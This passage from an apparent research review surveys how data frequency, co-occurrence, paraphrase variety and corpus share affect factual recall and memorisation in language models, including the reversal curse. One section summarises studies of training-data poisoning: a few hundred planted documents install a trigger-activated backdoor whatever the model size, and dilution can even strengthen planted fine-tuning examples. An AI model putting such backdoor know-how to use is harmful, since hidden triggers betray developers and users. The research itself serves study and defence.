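
*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows both causes in small models pretrained on English and then trained on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on text they had generated earlier. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter had spare capacity and improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by losing some English. Without the penalty, even models with spare capacity forgot,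 so capacity is necessary but not sufficient for keeping old patterns.

Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that real models store fewer facts than their capacity allows whenever the training data contain more factual information than they can hold, and fewer still when some facts are much more common than others. When they used the training loss to choose which data to remove, a 110-million-parameter model memorised 1.3 times as many facts about entities in Wikipedia, matching a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full set.

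One possible reason is that a way of allocating capacity can minimize the loss but still give poor recall. Suppose a model has 8 bits to store two people's home towns, which are equally common in the corpus and have 256 possibilities each. It can store one town completely or narrow both down to 16 possibilities. Both options reduce the loss equally, but the model gets about half of the answers right with the first and about 6% with the second. Likelihood training doesn't favor the first option, so removing one of the facts from the corpus can increase the number the model recalls by freeing all 8 bits for the other.

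The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If a pattern is too rare to meet the threshold for the best allocation, a developer has to raise its share of the corpus, remove competing material or train a larger model. If it is above the threshold but the model keeps forgetting it, spacing the examples more evenly may be enough.

### How far the results extend

The sudden jumps in recall depend partly on the artificial data. Gu and colleagues' biographies were equally common and similar in form, so they all crossed the threshold at nearly the same point. Pan and colleagues found that loss dropped sharply at a critical model size when their biographies were equally frequent, but declined gradually when the frequencies followed a power law. Facts in natural text vary widely in frequency and difficulty, so recall of any collection of them should rise more gradually. When Smith, Shock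 and colleagues (2026) asked models for scholarly references in *Predictable Confabulations*, they found that recall rose gradually with model size and topic frequency.

Networks can also use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, but the features then interfere with one another. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that a small artificial model without superposition kept only the most frequent features, while one with superposition kept many more, but less precisely. Large language models behaved like the model with superposition. Huang and colleagues' linear network gives each feature its own direction, so it probably overstates how completely a model leaves out rare patterns.

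The models in both main studies are small by current standards. Gu and colleagues used up to 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained that model on just 1 billion tokens with 10,000 biographies, and the cost kept them from repeating every experiment with other random seeds. Huang and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters and did not test models trained for unusually long on their data. Capacity still seems to matter at larger sizes. Li (2026) found in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that recall of obscure facts kept improving across open models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. However, those models had different training data, so the comparison cannot be used to locate a threshold frequency or distinguish poor allocation from forgetting.

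## Which kind of frequency predicts what a model recalls

To relate a model's recall to its training data, researchers have to decide what to count. They can use the count of one term, the co-occurrence count of a pair, the pair's share of the corpus, or the conditional probability of one term given the other. In natural text the four measures tend to rise and fall together, but changes to the toy corpus pull them apart:

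| Version of the toy corpus | Count of "Vanuatu" | Co-occurrences of Vanuatu and Port Vila | Pair's share of corpus | Probability of Port Vila given Vanuatu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 90 | 9% | 0.90 |
| Every sentence doubled | 200 | 180 | 9% | 0.90 |
| 100 times as many French sentences | 100 | 90 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 90 more sentences naming Nouméa | 190 | 90 | 8.3% | 0.47 |

Only the last column affects the distribution that minimises the loss. In real training, the pair's share also matters, and its count limits how many updates a model gets from it.

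### Single terms and pairs

For some relations, one linear formula (multiplication by a matrix, plus a constant) turns a model's internal vector for a subject into the vector from which the model predicts the answer. The formula for "plays the instrument" turns the vector for Miles Davis into one from which the model predicts "trumpet", and the same formula works for other musicians. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked which relations models encode this way. For each of 24 relations, they fitted a formula to eight examples, then used it to edit one subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. They scored each relation by the share of edits that worked.

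The scores correlated at 0.82 with the average co-occurrence count of subject and answer, against 0.66 with the subject's count and 0.59 with the answer's count. The scores averaged more than 90% when the average co-occurrence count was above about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Three models are too few to establish how this threshold depends on model size.

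In the OLMo models, the threshold held at every checkpoint tested, from 41 billion training tokens to 2 trillion. This helps distinguish the effect of count from that of share, because if the training data are well mixed, a pair's share stays constant during a run while its count grows. A relation that reaches 1,000 co-occurrences within 41 billion tokens has about 50 times the share of one that needs 2 trillion, yet both tended to have a linear encoding by the time they reached 1,000.

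However, linear encoding and recall are different. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, even though only 44% of the edits worked and stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average. The correlation of 0.82 is also across whole relations, not individual facts. When Merullo and colleagues tried to infer training-data counts from a model's internals, they estimated an answer's count to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their estimates of co-occurrence counts were barely better than guessing the average.

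Counting pairs accurately is hard because a text may call the Buffalo Bills "Buffalo" or "the team". *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) labelled the mentions of people, places and other entities throughout English Wikipedia, including pronouns and descriptions, and pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on it. It compared five predictors of accuracy on PopQA: the number of passages that mention both subject and answer, the number that mention each one, and the Wikipedia page views of each. The number of passages that mention both predicted accuracy best. The models answered 66% of questions about frequently co-occurring pairs correctly, but only 7.4% of all questions. Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on pairs with at least 100 shared passages.

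Even this count leaves much of the model's recall unexplained. Between checkpoints, the 1-billion-parameter model forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that appeared at most ten times. How passages refer to the entities may explain some of the difference, since among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly came slightly more often from passages that explicitly named both entities.

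### Thresholds in different languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer. After 1.7 trillion training tokens, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the probability of a correct answer. The correlation was weak after 41 billion tokens but had reached 0.95 after 125 billion.

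They also looked for the count that best separated recalled facts from the rest in each language:

| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 12 | 60% |
| French | 19 | 64% |
| English | 108 | 82% |
| Russian | 370 | 72% |
| Chinese | 502 | 75% |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of almost 300, and their accuracy figures make them look more predictive than they are. The model recalled about 80% of the facts in English, so always predicting success would be nearly as accurate as using the English threshold. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts that fell below the threshold, and these make up practically all of the threshold's errors.

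Liu and colleagues attribute many of the surprising successes to transfer from English, where the same facts were common. This transfer was small and mostly limited to relations involving names. Shared spelling also makes the counts less precise, since a document containing "France" and "Paris" may be in English or French. A fact's count in one language can therefore understate how much relevant text the model has seen, and a threshold measured in one language or model does not carry over to another.

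### Causal estimates

All of these results are correlations, and a pair that co-occurs often usually differs from a rare pair in other ways too. The most direct way to address this would be to retrain a model on altered data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues estimated the effect without retraining in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022). They drew a graph of their assumptions about which variables influence which others, and used it to decide what to hold constant when comparing predictions. They studied BERT and its relatives, older models that fill in a missing word instead of predicting the next one.

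They tested three influences on a model's answer. The exact sentence might occur in the corpus, the answer might be the commonest one for that wording whatever the subject, or it might be the one that co-occurs most with the subject whatever the question. The estimates below are in percentage points:

| Model | Exact sentence | Commonest answer for the wording | Commonest answer for the subject |
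|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Appearing most often with the subject thus made a word about 19 points more likely than the runner-up to be BERT-base's answer. For some prompts neither word was the correct answer, so this is evidence of a shortcut as well as of knowledge. The middle column corresponds to the blind model of the toy corpus, which answers "Paris" for every country.

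RoBERTa reverses the order of the two shortcuts, although Elazar and colleagues trained it on the same text as BERT. The effects varied even more with the type of question. For capitals, the word that most often appears with the subject had an effect of 58 points, averaged over 25 versions of BERT-base, while the most common answer for the wording had almost none. For genres, the most common answer for the wording had an effect of 50 points. The estimates also assume that the graph includes every common cause of the statistics and the predictions, which nobody can test from the data.

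### Conditional probability

A subject may appear often with the correct answer but even more often with a wrong one. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, therefore compared recall with the conditional probability of the answer given the subject, which they estimated from documents in the Pile. Models recalled fewer facts when this probability was low, and the pattern persisted in larger and fine-tuned models. When candidates were limited to the known answers for each type of question, choosing the one that co-occurred most with the subject was correct about 60% of the time, as often as GPT-J.

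In 38% of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that co-occurred with the subject more often than the right answer did. Asked who owns Bell Labs, for example, it answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, instead of Nokia, which appears with it in 1,744. The proportion of such errors rose from 0% for the right answers with the highest conditional probability to 95% for those with the lowest. Part of that rise is arithmetic, because when the right answer seldom appears with the subject, many other words appear with it more often.

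The conditional probability in these experiments doesn't account for what the question asks about the subject. Likelihood training fits the probability of a token given its whole context, and "Bell Labs is owned by" is a much narrower context than the presence of "Bell Labs" somewhere in a document. Counting exact contexts is usually impractical because facts appear in so many wordings, but some grammatical patterns are common enough to count.

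van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used the pattern "In 1960 there", which "was" normally follows, whereas "will" may follow a future year. They defined a model's implied current year as the first one after which present and future verbs are more likely than past ones. They compared this year in two OLMo 2 models with counts from samples of the training data. One set of counts covered verbs directly after the exact phrase, and the other covered any year and verb in the same sentence:

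| Source | After first stage of pretraining | After second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts after the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

In the first stage, the year implied by the exact-phrase counts was within two years of the year implied by each model, while the sentence counts were four and five years off. In the second stage, both sets of counts came within a year. That stage used a smaller corpus with more recent dates, and its proportions shifted the models' implied year despite the much larger amount of earlier text. A running total of all past occurrences would probably have shifted less.

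The count of a single term was a poor predictor in this case. When asked for the current year after the first stage, the base models gave answers that averaged 2015 and 2016, although 2008 was the year that most often followed "In" in the data. The models consistently named 2023 only after instruction tuning on data in which 2023 was the most common year.

### Count against share

An ideal test of count against share would hold one constant and vary the other. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, came close by inserting the same passages, biographies and test questions, each between 0 and 256 times, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They removed ordinary documents that matched the inserted texts so that the counts would be accurate, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

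With the same number of repeats, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every test, so count alone cannot predict memorisation. Wei and colleagues conclude that frequency relative to corpus size determines it, but their comparison does not establish this. If only relative frequency mattered, 64 repeats in the larger corpus should have nearly the same effect as 16 in the smaller one, because the relative frequencies differ by only a fifth. Weaker memorisation at equal counts shows that corpus size matters, but not that five times as many repeats would offset a corpus five times as large.

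Recall also depends on when a text appears in training. In models with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training had left no measurable memory by the end. Texts inserted only in the last quarter left more than texts spread over the whole run. The models saw the same texts equally often in corpora of equal size, so forgetting can explain the difference but count and share cannot.

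Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about dilution. They studied documents planted in a corpus to make a model misbehave whenever a trigger phrase appears. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. About 250 planted documents had a similar effect at every model size, while 100 did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens in the smallest model's standard run and 0.00016% in the largest model's, a more than twentyfold difference.

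Model size mostly increased with corpus size, and larger models learn from fewer examples, so their efficiency could have offset the dilution. To check this, the study also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and the effect was again similar. This rules out a strong dependence on share within a fourfold range, but it doesn't separate the effects of model size and share over the whole twentyfold range.

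The disagreement with Hubble is more likely to come from the content of the planted text than from the spacing of the documents. All 250 planted documents teach the same simple response, whereas each of Hubble's texts contains its own details, which take more capacity to store and can fade separately. The measurements differ too. The planted behaviour far exceeded the threshold for success, so a moderate weakening might not have counted as a failure, while Hubble's tests included direct measures of loss. Spacing does not explain the disagreement, because 250 documents in the largest corpus come to about one per billion tokens. That falls between Hubble's rates for 256 repeats, which are one per 0.4 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 2 billion in the larger.

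In another experiment by Souly and colleagues, later training on clean text gradually weakened a planted behaviour, so a fixed count does not guarantee a lasting effect. They suggest that a model may need a certain number of separate updates on the planted text. Fine-tuning results also suggest that the number of updates matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting planted examples with clean ones can strengthen their effect. One pass over a large dataset gave similar results to ten passes over a small one when the number of update steps was the same. The type of clean data also mattered, and the effect disappeared with general instruction data alone.

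The effect of dilution depends on what limits learning. A model with spare capacity may need only enough updates on an association to learn it, in which case a threshold in counts makes sense. For a model short of capacity, more exposures at the same share may not help, as Gu and colleagues found with their biographies. The OLMo and Hubble results fall between these cases. No experiment has varied count, share and model size independently for the same association.

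### Associations in a separate context

The planted documents may also resist dilution because a trigger phrase rarely occurs in ordinary text. This is an inference from the gradient formula, in which continuations of the same context compete for probability, and nobody has tested it directly.

Suppose someone adds 250 sentences to the toy corpus saying that the capital of France is Lyon. Lyon's share of the continuations of "The capital of France is" rises from 1% to 23% (259 of 1,150). In the version with 100 times as many French sentences, the same addition raises it only from 1% to 1.3%. Now suppose the 250 sentences instead name Lyon as the capital of an invented country. Only those sentences contain that context, so the best model gives Lyon a probability of 100% in both corpora.

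An association should therefore depend on the number of opposing examples only when they share its context. The closest experimental evidence comes from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025), in which Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models on synthetic facts, where a common and a rare fact shared part of their context. The rate at which models gave the common fact's answer to the rare fact's question rose in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio between the two facts' frequencies, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. It also rose with the logarithm of the length of the whole context relative to the part that distinguished the rare fact. Facts with less in common therefore interfered less, as the argument predicts.

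In the same experiments, larger models showed more interference, which seems to conflict with the evidence that larger models learn rarer facts. The synthetic corpora were tiny, and the comparison mixed several model families, so the trend may not apply to pretraining.

A separate context also offers only partial protection. Contexts share parameters and capacity, so ordinary text can overwrite what the model has learned. In Hubble, a larger corpus weakened the model's memory of details from biographies of made-up people, even though hardly any other text would have contradicted those details.

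### Stored facts against the prompt

Frequency also helps predict whether a stored fact overrides a prompt that contradicts it. The 2023 study of capitals, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found that the frequency of both the country and the false city mattered. Pythia models were less likely to repeat a well-known city from the prompt, such as Beijing, than an obscure one, such as Palikir, however common the country's name was. As model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the models gave the memorised capital more often, first for the most frequently mentioned countries and then for rarer ones.

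Gottesman and colleagues later repeated this kind of test using counts of pairs. They took PopQA questions that their 1-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at some point in training and stated a false answer in the prompt. For France, the prompt might say that the capital is Rome. Every false answer was of the right type and co-occurred with the subject somewhere in the corpus. They compared pairs that co-occurred in at most ten training steps with those that co-occurred in at least 100.

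The true pair's frequency had the largest effect. The model accepted the false answer most readily when the subject and the true answer had rarely appeared together. It was also more likely to accept a false answer that had rarely appeared with the subject. This is surprising, since one might expect the model to accept Rome more readily if it had often seen France and Rome together. Perhaps the model had learned some other relation between the two, which made the false statement less plausible, but the experiment did not test this.

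At the first checkpoint, after 10,000 steps, the model accepted between 58% and 78% of the false answers, depending on how frequent the pairs were. After about one pass through the corpus, facts with strong associations had become much harder to override. For facts with weaker associations, acceptance of false answers fell, partly recovered and fell again. Facts on which the model had switched between right and wrong answers during training were easier to override at the end. These results come from a small model trained on 3.6 billion distinct tokens, so they don't show whether frequency still matters in models trained on trillions, where Fouilhé and colleagues often found no clear effect.

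A prompt can change one answer without changing a closely related association. When van Adrichem and colleagues told instruction-tuned models what year it was, the models named that year in 94.6% of cases, across 351 target years, but changed their verb tenses to match in only 1.7%. Frequency may be part of the reason, since a vast number of sentences link years to tenses, while the models learned to state the current year mainly in instruction tuning. The two tasks also rely on different internal mechanisms, which may also contribute to the gap.

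## Variety of contexts compared with repetition

The counts in the previous section give every mention of a fact equal weight, even though a sentence copied word for word on a hundred web pages is different training data from a fact that a hundred writers each state in their own words.

### One wording or a hundred

A fact's frequency is the number of passages that state it, including copies, and its breadth is the number of distinct passages. One sentence seen 100 times has a frequency of 100 and a breadth of 1, while 100 different wordings seen once each have the same frequency and a breadth of 100. Breadth counts a moved comma the same as a switch from a news report to a conversation, so it also matters whether the passages differ in their words, order, surrounding text or kind of document.

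If an answer always follows its context in the corpus, the best possible model should give it a probability of 100% in that context, whether the corpus repeats one context or contains many different ones. When a question is worded in a way that the corpus doesn't contain, the prediction depends on what carries over from other contexts.

If the invented sentence "Ada Quill, who keeps eleven geese, grew up in Tarnock" is the only text about Quill, a model can predict the town from her name or from the geese, and the loss is the same either way. If a hundred differently worded sentences say where she grew up, the geese might appear in only one of them, but her name appears in all of them.

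In a simple model, the town's logit is the sum of two weights, one for the name and one for whatever else is specific to the passage. Both start at zero, and each is updated whenever its cue appears. Training on 100 copies of one passage updates the two weights equally, while training on 100 different wordings updates the name's weight 100 times as often as the weight for any one wording. If training continues until the town's logit is 8 above those of 199 other towns, the town's probability is 94%. When a question then supplies only the name, the probability falls to 22% in the model trained on copies, because the name's weight supplies only half of the logit. In the model trained on varied wordings, it is 93%.

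### Varied biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same effect in real networks. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and the employer's city. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

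With one biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but still got only 33% of them right. Training a larger model until it had seen each biography 1,350 times did not help. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled. Varying only the wording across the five biographies gave 41%, and varying only the sentence order gave 70%.

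To see which cues the model was using, Allen-Zhu and Li stopped partway through a biography and trained a simple classifier to predict the remaining facts from the model's internal values. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where it reached nearly 100%, so the model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences. When the model had been trained on varied biographies of each person, the classifier could predict all six facts almost perfectly from the person's name alone, before the text had stated any of them.

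A fact does not always need to appear in varied contexts for a model to learn it. Adding another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data raised accuracy on people with only one biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the varied biographies to store this kind of fact under the person's name, and then done the same for people with only one biography.

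### Co-occurrence and usable facts

A model may give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" only because "Paris" tends to appear near "France" and "capital". Such a model would also predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is not". Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) tested for this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* by fine-tuning models on invented facts about countries, cities and animals, each stated in ten ways. The models gave the right city a much higher probability than other cities, but that probability stayed about the same when "not" was added.

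They also wrote passages that never state the fact directly. One such passage gives London, Paris and Rome a colour each and then says that the capital of France is green. All three cities co-occur with France equally often, so co-occurrence does not help to predict "green". The model has to connect France to Paris and then look up the colour. Both kinds of text taught Llama 3 8B to answer simple questions, but the results on other tasks differed:

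| Task | Direct statements | Indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Comparing two cities' animals | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Combining two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The indirect passages list several candidates, as multiple-choice questions do, so the shared format may explain some of the gain on that task. It is less likely to explain the gain on combining two facts. The ten direct wordings were varied by a simple count, but in all of them a model could predict the answer from the co-occurrence of country and city alone.

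O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, measured the difference between stating a fact and using it. One of their invented facts is that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C, and one question asks whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepts an answer that only restates the fact, while strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt.

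After fine-tuning on one statement in two fixed formats, Qwen3 models scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Those examples included consequences of the fact, so the models might simply have practiced for the test. A control therefore used 24 prompts that only asked for the fact or restated it. After 192 training steps, the gap was 5.4 points with these prompts, compared with 27.4 points with the two fixed formats. Training on the fixed formats for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve performance on questions that required using the fact.

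O'Neill and colleagues also taught the models 20 facts in sequence. At the end, the 4-billion-parameter model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if every fact had been taught as a repeated statement, and 46% if every fact had been taught with varied examples. A further experiment showed that this difference came from how the later facts were taught. Accuracy on an earlier fact was still 44% to 48% when the ten facts after it were taught with varied examples, but 8% to 9% when they were taught as repeated statements. How the earlier fact itself had been taught made no clear difference.

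The size of the updates may explain part of this, since 24 steps on one sentence moved the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples. Repetition also did not fully erase the earlier facts. When a model failed every question about a fact, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the log probability it had gained, and most wrong answers contained material from a later fact.

### Too much variety

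More variety is not always better for learning grammar, because a learner first has to find out which words belong together. In "the dogs in the park bark", the verb agrees with its subject, "dogs", and not with the nearest noun, "park". In most sentences, though, the verb agrees with both its subject and the nearest noun.

Hobbs and McCoy (2026), in *Collocational bootstrapping*, proposed that learners can use co-occurrence to choose between the rules. "Barks" occurs with "dog" more often than with "park", which suggests that the verb depends on "dog" even in a sentence where both nouns are singular. After many such cases, the learner can generalise from particular words to the position of the subject.

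They tested this with small transformers, each trained on a set of 12,000 different artificial sentences. The nouns in each training sentence were either all singular or all plural, so no sentence showed which rule was right. The sets differed in how predictable a verb's subject was. Each verb had 30 possible subjects, and the probability of its r-th most common subject was proportional to 1/r^α. When α is 0, all 30 are equally likely. When α is 1.4, the most common subject accounts for about 41% of the verb's occurrences, and when α is 3, about 83%.

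At low α, the models did badly when the other nouns differed in number from the subject, because nothing in training had distinguished the subject from those nouns. At high α, they handled such sentences when the subject and verb were a familiar pair but failed on new pairs, because they had learned specific combinations. Around α = 1.4, they were nearly perfect even on new pairs with misleading nouns.

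Each set had the same number of different sentences, but the sets differed in how evenly those sentences were spread over the possible pairs. Hobbs and McCoy found an α of 1.43 in speech to English-learning children, though they caution against reading much into the match because the sentences in their sets were far simpler than real speech.

### The reversal curse

Paraphrases can also vary in wording without varying something a question depends on, such as whether a name comes before or after its description. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about fictional celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact had 30 paraphrases, all in the same order. When the name came first in training, the largest model gave the right description 50% of the time, but it never gave the right name from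 the description, and it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. When the description came first, the model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time and the right description from the name 0.1% of the time.

The reversal curse is this failure to answer a reversed question about a fact learned in one direction, usually summarized as "A is B" does not teach "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B is not always valid. For example, "Paris is a city" does not imply that a city is Paris. A fair test therefore needs a pair of inverse relations, such as "parent of" and "child of".

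The failure is unsurprising given the likelihood objective. In the toy corpus, every sentence about Vanuatu names the country before the city. The context "Port Vila is the capital of" never occurs, so its logits get no direct gradient, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss with any distribution in that context. One could compute the reverse probability from the forward ones by Bayes' rule, but the loss does not require a model's predictions in different contexts to agree in this way.

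When a context never appeared in training, the model's predictions must come from parameters it shares with contexts that did. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, analysed this in a one-layer transformer that learns who is married to whom. The model's knowledge is effectively a table of weights from each input name to each output name. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" increases the weight from Alice to Bob but leaves the weights from Bob to all the possible wives equal, so the model cannot identify Alice as Bob's wife.

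They then added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which increase the weights from Alice to Alice and from Bob to Bob. Three of the couple's four weights are then positive. Gradient descent tends towards the simplest table that fits the data, and in that table the fourth weight, from Bob to Alice, is also positive. The proof assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband". In a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters, adding this kind of statement raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to as much as 50%. The researchers also include "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" in this category, although it comes closer to stating the reverse.

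*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared next-token training with two methods that hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in. Next-token models scored close to zero on facts whose reversed form was held out of training, even though training included many other facts in both directions. The fill-in methods scored between 17% and 100%, depending on the method and dataset. When the researchers never hid the first name, so that the model never had to predict it from the second, accuracy dropped to 0%.

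Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions separately. Their internal values for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier could not reliably tell these pairs from some pairs of different facts. A more complicated link between the two directions might still exist.

Training on facts stated in both orders also works. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the reversal failure to word order rather than a misunderstanding of inverse relations, and reports that training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal. Natural text states well-known facts in both orders but often states rare ones in only one. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens. They addressed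 it by training on each text a second time with its words reversed but names left intact.

### When paraphrases do not help

Paraphrases sometimes have no advantage over copies, even for questions in the same direction. Chang, Park and colleagues (*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, 2024) resumed the pretraining of OLMo-7B and inserted passages about fictional subjects ten times each, at intervals of 100 steps. Each exposure to a copy raised the probability of the facts more than exposure to a paraphrase did, even in sentences with new wording. The model also forgot facts faster when it had learned them from copies, and by the end the two methods had raised the probability by about the same amount.

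In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict with the biography experiments mainly to batch size. They continued pretraining OLMo 2 models on 36 recent scientific papers, legal opinions and medical reports, mixing the documents with general text in every batch. In a 7-billion-parameter model with batches of 64 sequences, repeating the original documents helped for about 20 exposures and then made the model worse, while paraphrases kept helping until about 40. With batches of 256, the extra general text prevented most of this overfitting, and paraphrases lost their advantage. Allen-Zhu and Li had used batches of 96 sequences, while Chang, Park and colleagues had used batches of 2,048.

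The number of exposures probably matters too. Ten copies are fewer than the 20 at which repetition began to do harm, whereas the biography models saw each text hundreds of times. The benefit of paraphrases also depends on model size, as they slightly harmed the 1-billion-parameter model. *Knowledge-Instruct* (2025) reports that the gains from paraphrasing began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact in a fine-tuned Llama model.

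Greater changes to the text helped where paraphrases did not. Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers. They kept the number of tokens about the documents equal in all conditions. With batches of 1,024, close to ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model scored as follows on multiple-choice questions:

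| Added text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewrites | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewrites only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model trained only on rewrites gave the originals' exact phrases a lower probability than the model trained on the originals did, but it was better at answering questions about the originals. This gain seems unlikely to come from knowledge the rewriting model added, because rewrites from weaker models worked about as well. The experiment lasted only 100 steps, and a 1-billion-parameter model gained little from rewrites in the main experiments.

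### Breadth or a higher effective count

Variety might help because each mention changes the model more. The hundredth copy of a memorised sentence has little effect, while a new wording still produces prediction error for training to reduce. On this view, a hundred wordings have a higher effective count than a hundred copies, so the benefit of variety is an effect of frequency.

The failure of long repetition to catch up, whether over 1,350 passes or 192 steps, does not refute this, because further copies may add almost nothing to the effective count once the model has memorised the sentence. The rewritten documents are better evidence against it, since the model learned more from them even though they contained the tested answers less often than the originals or the paraphrases did. The reversal experiments provide still stronger evidence. Thirty wordings in one order were enough for high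 accuracy in that direction but added nothing detectable in the other, so a single effective count for the fact cannot predict both results.

Counting each cue separately would fit better, with breadth affecting which links are updated and frequency affecting how many updates there are. In the example of Ada Quill, copies equally strengthen the links to the town from her name and from the geese, while new wordings mostly strengthen the link from her name. Neither strengthens a link from the town to her name unless some text puts the town first.

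The size of the updates does not distinguish between the two explanations either. O'Neill and colleagues, who trained on one example at a time, found that repetition changed the weights more than variety did. Lee and colleagues mixed their documents with general text and found that variety changed the weights more.

In natural text, facts that occur more often usually also occur in more wordings. The correlations between co-occurrence counts and recall in the previous section therefore partly reflect this variety. The gains from adding short biographical entries to Wikipedia text may partly reflect it too, because the added entries raised both frequency and variety.

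## Memorisation of exact text and of isolated facts

In the biography experiments, models that saw only one text about each person could recite it almost perfectly but rarely answered questions about it correctly. Memorisation includes storing exact text, as these models did, and storing isolated facts that a model can't infer from anything else it has read, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

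A model can reproduce a passage word for word for several reasons. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the passages that Pythia models memorised into three categories by the likely reason. It counts a passage as memorised if the model, given 32 tokens of it, continues with exactly the next 32. Recitation is reproducing text that occurs at least six times in the corpus. Reconstruction is continuing a repeated phrase or a regular series, which a model could do without having seen the passage. Recollection covers all other memorised passages, which are mostly rare text.

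| Kind | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation | A Bible verse listing who will not inherit the kingdom of God | 175 |
| Reconstruction | The numbers 181, 182, 183 and so on up to 202 | 2 |
| Recollection | The opening of an encyclopaedia-style entry on Revava, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank | 2 |

The 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 1.87 million passages, of which 84% were recitation, 3% reconstruction and 13% recollection. (The paper gives 11% for recollection and describes a late jump in reconstruction, but neither matches its own counts.) Compared with the 70-million-parameter model, it recited about 4 times as many passages, reconstructed 1.8 times as many and recollected 13.5 times as many. Memorisation of rare text therefore grows proportionally most with model size. Some of this text is less isolated than its low duplicate count suggests, because many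 recollected passages were variants of common legal or religious texts, or code with a pattern that the researchers' rules did not detect.

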